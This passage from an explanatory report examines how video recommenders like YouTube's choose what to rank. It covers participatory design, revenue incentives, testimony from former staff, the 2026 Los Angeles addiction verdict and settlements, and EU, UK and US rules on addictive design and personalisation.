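- **Participation.** Users, creators and others could help to design the system and settle its trade-offs.
- **Learning through interaction.** The recommender could ask about people's goals as it goes along instead of inferring them from what they watch.
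- **Considered judgement.** People could assess their recommendations after they have had information and time to think, as in the monthly review.

Their example of participation is a volunteer food-delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to match donations with recipients. The researchers who built the system reported that it distributed food better and that people saw it as fairer.

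The service used a Borda vote, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. If three groups vote on three possible feeds, for example, each group's first choice gets 2 points, its second gets 1 and its third gets 0.

| Group | Feed X | Feed Y | Feed Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Creators | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| People who appear in videos | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 2 |

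Feed Y wins. If only viewers and creators voted, all three feeds would tie at 2 points. The result depends on who has a vote, and that has to be decided before the vote is held. A food-delivery service can list the people it affects, but YouTube would struggle to list even the main groups.

### Controls that work in both directions

A platform that can measure a quality can promote or suppress it. Vendrov and Nixon warn that an objective that can reduce anger can also be used to increase it. In Alexandria's formula, changing the weight on anger from −1 to 1 fills the feed with angry posts instead of removing them. Vendrov and Nixon add that a company could use the same tools to hide criticism of itself, and that a recommender with information about people's long-term goals has more ways to insert itself into their lives.

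The experiment on X showed that ranking by engagement can amplify anger without measuring it, so refusing to build an anger classifier wouldn't keep anger out of the feed. But a classifier would add a new risk, because a government or company could use it to amplify anger about one subject in one region, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from a change in what people were watching. Controls that viewers set for themselves are safer in this respect than a single setting for everyone, provided the platform follows them.

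A feed that suppresses anger would also suppress warranted anger. Vendrov and Nixon give the examples of anger at genocide and at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. A rule against upsetting videos would penalise reports on either.

The table lists the strongest kind of evidence for each proposal. "Live deployment" means a platform has used the proposal, which doesn't by itself show that viewers benefited.

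| Proposal | Evidence | What it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Content Depth Score | Simulation | 13 recommenders on past short-video data |
| Chosen mix of categories (NAILS) | Simulation | Past data from a Danish newspaper |
| Retention and early indicators | Live deployment | Social media and short-video apps |
| Monthly review by the viewer | Argument | Some use in the industry, without published results |
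| Mixing in niche items | Simulation | A mathematical model with invented viewers |
| Bridging | Live deployment for notes, argument for ranking videos | Community Notes on X |
| "Not interested" and similar buttons | Live deployment | 139 automated accounts and 22,722 volunteers on YouTube |
| Requests in plain language | Small trial of CTRL-Rec, live deployment of Custom Feeds | 19 Letterboxd users; YouTube in the United States |
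| Choosing values (Alexandria) | Small trial | 12 interviews and 257 users of X |
| Participation by everyone affected | Small trial | A food-delivery service |

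## How revenue, courts and laws bear on the choice of objective

YouTube sells advertisements before, during and beside its videos, so a longer visit gives it more to sell. Its advertising income is roughly

income = minutes watched × ads per minute × price per ad

Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, reported $36.1 billion in YouTube advertising revenue for 2024. If that revenue rises in proportion to viewing, a 0.1 percent increase in viewing is worth about $36 million a year. Creators benefit too, because YouTube pays them 55 percent of the advertising revenue from their longer videos.

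More viewing doesn't always bring in more revenue. People who pay for YouTube Premium see no ads, so an extra hour of viewing from them brings in nothing directly. The price of an ad also depends on the videos it runs beside. In 2017, several large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after their ads ran beside extremist videos.

### When a better objective pays for itself

YouTube argues that responsible ranking is good for business, because neither viewers nor advertisers want to be associated with harmful videos. Its best published evidence is that watch time rose after it demoted tabloid videos.

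The argument holds when the gains outlast the minutes lost. Suppose a new ranker cuts average viewing from 60 minutes a day to 54, but people keep using the service for 24 months instead of 20. With the same ads at the same prices, income per person rises by 8 percent. If they stay for only 21 months, it falls by 5.5 percent. In general, the platform gains if

(1 − *m*)(1 + *r*)(1 + *a*) > 1

where *m* is the fraction of daily viewing lost, *r* is the proportional increase in how long people stay, and *a* is the proportional increase in the price of ads. A 10 percent loss of viewing needs a gain of about 11 percent elsewhere. A company that tests for two weeks would see the loss and miss most of the gain.

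Harm to other people doesn't appear in this formula. If a video persuades someone to refuse a vaccine, the platform loses money only if advertisers, courts or regulators react.

Some changes that viewers like reduce a platform's revenue. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Purpose Mode, a browser extension that removes infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations from social media sites. According to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, people in a small study felt less distracted and spent about 21 fewer minutes a day on the sites, and some liked the sites more. A platform that made the same changes would lose the advertising revenue from those minutes.

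A platform can lose more from such a change when it has rivals. In an invented example, a platform that turns off autoplay loses 10 units of viewing, 6 of them to its rival.

| | Viewing on platform A | Viewing on platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep autoplay | 100 | 100 |
| Only A turns it off | 90 | 106 |
| Both turn it off | 96 | 96 |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more units by keeping autoplay. A rule that applied to both would leave each of them 4 units worse off. Holt (2026) reported in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to limit teenagers' time on its apps, then called on YouTube and TikTok to do the same. The smaller loss under a shared rule may be why Meta called on them, though it may also have believed that the limits were good for teenagers.

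Competition could instead reward the better feed if viewers could tell which one it was, as the agents in Carvalho's simulation could.

### What former staff have said

Guillaume Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendations until Google fired him in 2013. He told the Guardian in 2018 that watch time had been the priority and that "everything else was considered a distraction". He and some colleagues had proposed ways to show people more varied videos. Chaslot believes Google fired him for pushing for change, although the official reason was his performance.

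Yonatan Zunger, a former Google privacy engineer, gave Bloomberg a similar account in 2019. Before leaving in 2016, he suggested that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. YouTube turned him down. In 2012 the company had set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016. A team with that target has a reason to reject a change that reduces viewing time, even if nobody on the team wants harmful videos to spread.

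Chaslot left before YouTube relied much on surveys, so he can't say how the present ranker works. His account of the early years is credible, though, because it agrees with YouTube's 2012 posts. YouTube adopted something close to Zunger's proposal in 2019, so the company could change course, but it did so only after years of public criticism.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering leader at Facebook, has described the same pressure at Meta. He told Scientific American that infinite scroll and autoplay "were designed to increase the amount of time spent" and had no meaningful safety review. Instagram used to show people who had seen every new post a message that they were "all caught up", but it later added suggested posts below the message so that they could keep scrolling. Béjar estimated that when he worked at Meta again from 2019 to 2021, it had about 30,000 engineers, and fewer than 20 people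 on the part of its well-being team that dealt with suicide and other serious problems among teenagers.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their services and failed to warn users of the risks. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) called the lawsuit the first of its kind. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, had started using YouTube at age six. She said she became addicted to both it and Instagram as a child, and that this worsened her mental health.

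Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay and the systems that keep supplying new material. They said little about particular videos because Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The companies replied that nobody could blame their services for complex mental health problems. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

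Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the jury saw internal Meta documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the service. These documents are evidence of Meta's aims, but they don't show what YouTube's ranker was predicting or how YouTube's engineers chose when to use autoplay.

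The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of it to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, as Law360 reported in *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). YouTube's share of the total was therefore $1.8 million.

On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Google and Meta a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 doesn't cover their design choices, and noted that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed on 13 July (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

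Two law professors disagree about whether her distinction between design and content will survive. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska compares social media to a slot machine that knows your favourite games and automatically starts the next round, and he says the plaintiffs' claim is about the machine. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University replies that choosing, arranging and distributing content is what publishers do. He argues that if plaintiffs can sue over design instead, they always will, and Section 230 will protect almost nothing.

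A ranker's objective is a hard legal case. A court could order a company to turn off autoplay without considering any video. An order to demote a conspiracy documentary would depend on what the documentary claims, and Section 230 was meant to keep that sort of judgement out of court. An order to stop ranking by watch time would name no subject or opinion, but it would change which videos people see. The verdict doesn't settle whether a court could make such an order, and it doesn't identify an objective that would have been safe.

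### Settlements and what they change

A $1.8 million award is trivial for YouTube, but there are thousands of similar lawsuits. YouTube reached a confidential settlement in June 2026, about a month before another Los Angeles trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). It had already paid slightly more than $2 million to a school district in Kentucky. By November, according to Bloomberg's sources, it had agreed in principle to pay thousands of other districts about $3 billion and add safeguards for teenagers (Claims Journal, 2026, *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims*). The deal still needs most of the districts to sign. The next federal trial, between a school district in Tucson and Meta, TikTok and Snap, is due in February 2027.

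Three billion dollars is about one month of YouTube's 2024 advertising revenue, or more than eight years of losses from a change that cuts that revenue by 1 percent. The threat of further payments on this scale could therefore make a less engaging ranker the cheaper choice, but only if changing the ranker would reduce the company's future liability.

Meta's settlement with 48 American states, worth up to $18 billion over ten years, shows most clearly what changes companies will accept. It blocks users under 18 between midnight and 6 a.m. and limits them to two hours a day, though a parent can agree to lift the daily limit. Teenagers can also turn off autoplay or choose a chronological feed. ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) quotes Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay, who was disappointed that the settlement leaves recommendation algorithms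 on by default. Béjar compared the daily limit to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day.

A time limit changes the incentive for some users. Once a teenager regularly reaches a two-hour limit, a more engaging feed can't add to their daily watch time. But it can still bring back a teenager who watches for 40 minutes, and the ranker can keep choosing videos by expected watch time until the user reaches the limit.

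### What the laws ask of a recommender

The main rules and proposals affect a watch-time ranker in different ways.

| Rule | Status | Effect on a ranker that maximises watch time |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | In force | The platform must assess and reduce serious risks, which may require a different objective |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | In force | The platform must disclose its main parameters but can keep them |
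| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | The largest platforms must offer a feed that doesn't use profiling |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Users could switch off addictive features |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Children would face age and time limits, and platforms would face design rules |
| California's SB 976 | Passed in 2024, challenged in court | Minors would need a parent's consent for a personalised feed |
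| British proposal on public-service news | Consultation | Certain news providers would get more prominence |

Article 27 requires a platform to state the main criteria behind its recommendations and why some matter more than others. A platform could truthfully list watch time, likes and survey answers without publishing their weights. In the running example, changing the weight on satisfaction from 1 to 2 moved the tutorial above the conspiracy documentary, so no one can predict from a list of signals alone which video will rank higher.

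Articles 34 and 35 go further because they concern results. Large platforms must examine how their recommenders contribute to systemic risks, including risks to mental health, and take effective steps to reduce them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares these duties with TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos that are allowed individually but may be harmful in large numbers. The report doesn't specify how much repetition the company tolerates. TikTok supported its rating of the remaining risk partly with removal figures for videos that broke its rules, but dispersion deals with videos that don't break them. A more useful measure would be how often someone who watches one video about body image gets, say, five more among the next twenty.

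The European Commission has so far issued three preliminary findings about these designs:

- In February 2026, it found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations could put people into "autopilot mode". A fine could reach 6 percent of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, or about $11 billion if the company met its reported 2025 sales target. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.
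- In July, it told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*.
- In November, it found that TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

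None of these is a final decision. The November finding comes closest to addressing the objective, because it criticises how the feed turns interaction into further recommendations. But TikTok might be able to comply by limiting repetition on a few sensitive subjects and ranking everything else as before.

Article 28 already requires a high level of safety for children. Guidelines from July 2025 suggest adapting recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*), but they aren't legally binding (Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*). The KIDS Act would replace some of the vagueness with binding design rules for social networks and video platforms. It would also set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account, with parent-controlled accounts and a one-hour daily limit for those from 13 to 15 (Smalley, 2026, *European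 Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies the KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both still need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover and would apply a year after entering into force, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026).

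The EU's digital fairness proposal would give people an off switch for addictive features. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes parts of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much to users. This objection is strong for features that are on by default because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reflective self has to find the switch before the impulsive self starts watching. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, wants binding rules on the design itself.

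### Switching off personalisation

Article 38 gives people a feed that doesn't use their personal history, but it doesn't specify what that feed should maximise. The platform could still show everyone the videos with the highest average watch time.

Suppose the conspiracy documentary has an expected watch time of 1.10 minutes for one viewer in ten and 0.05 for the rest. A ranker that still maximises watch time but isn't personalised would use the average, about 0.16, and place the documentary well below a tutorial that scores 0.54 with everyone. The documentary's fans would no longer find it at the top. If it had broader appeal and averaged 0.60, it would come first for everybody, including people to whom a personalised ranker would never have shown it.

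A chronological feed avoids this because it makes no predictions. But it gives more exposure to accounts that post often, and it works poorly for finding a tutorial from a channel the viewer has never heard of.

SB 976 would make a feed without personalisation the default for minors in California. A platform would need a parent's consent to give a minor an "addictive feed", defined as one that selects or ranks users' posts using information about the person or their device, with exceptions such as searches and accounts the person follows. The definition doesn't mention watch time, so it covers feeds personalised for educational value as well as those personalised to increase watch time.

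NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the law under the First Amendment. In September 2025, a federal appeals court largely declined to block the rules on feeds while the case continued, but it blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. The litigation continued in 2026.

In the US, a recommender's objective may affect how far the First Amendment protects its rankings. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about what to include in a feed as protected expression when they reflect its own content standards. It left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. A ranker that purely maximises engagement could therefore have less protection than one that demotes videos its owner considers false. If courts accept that distinction, companies would have a legal reason to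 say that their rankings express editorial judgement, and governments would find it easier to regulate rankings that only maximise engagement.

### Requiring a preference for certain sources

The British proposal would keep personalised recommendations but change what they favour. In July 2025, the media regulator Ofcom urged that programmes from public-service broadcasters, such as the BBC, be easy to find on YouTube, and recommended legislation if necessary. The consultation is about giving public-service news greater prominence.

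A platform could comply by multiplying the score of an eligible news video. If a BBC report scored 0.30 and a rival commentary 0.50, the report would need a multiplier above 1.67 to rank first. Reserving a place for the report on the homepage would have the same effect without changing the scores.

Either version adds a value that doesn't come from viewers' behaviour, but it attaches to the broadcaster rather than the video. A careless report from an eligible broadcaster would get a boost that a careful investigation by an independent journalist wouldn't. The government would also have to decide who is eligible, a power that might be fairly harmless where broadcasters are independent but much less so where they aren't. Most of YouTube isn't news, so the rule wouldn't help with choosing between a tutorial and falsely labelled match highlights.

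### Objections to regulation

According to Goldman, Meta and Google could challenge the Los Angeles verdict on grounds besides free expression. They could argue that product liability law developed for physical products and injuries, and that the plaintiff didn't clearly prove causation because she had suffered earlier trauma. The jury decided that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person. A legislator can't learn from that finding, or from the audits of recommendations, how many people autoplay harms or how much.

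Official estimates have a related weakness. The Commission calculated that its Digital Fairness proposals could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. Counting lost time requires judging which minutes people would rather have spent elsewhere, and viewing records don't show that. Still, waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, since the companies hold most of the data and run most of the experiments.

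Rules for children also require platforms to find out which users are children. RTÉ has reported that NetChoice is asking courts to strike down age-verification requirements. Suppose a service has 85 million adult users and its software mistakes 5 percent of them for minors. More than 4 million adults would have to prove their age or accept a restricted feed. Meta's settlement sets targets for the opposite error, treating minors as adults, and requires regular outside audits. Age checks would be unnecessary if a rule governed what the ranker maximises for every user, but none of the rules and proposals above does that.
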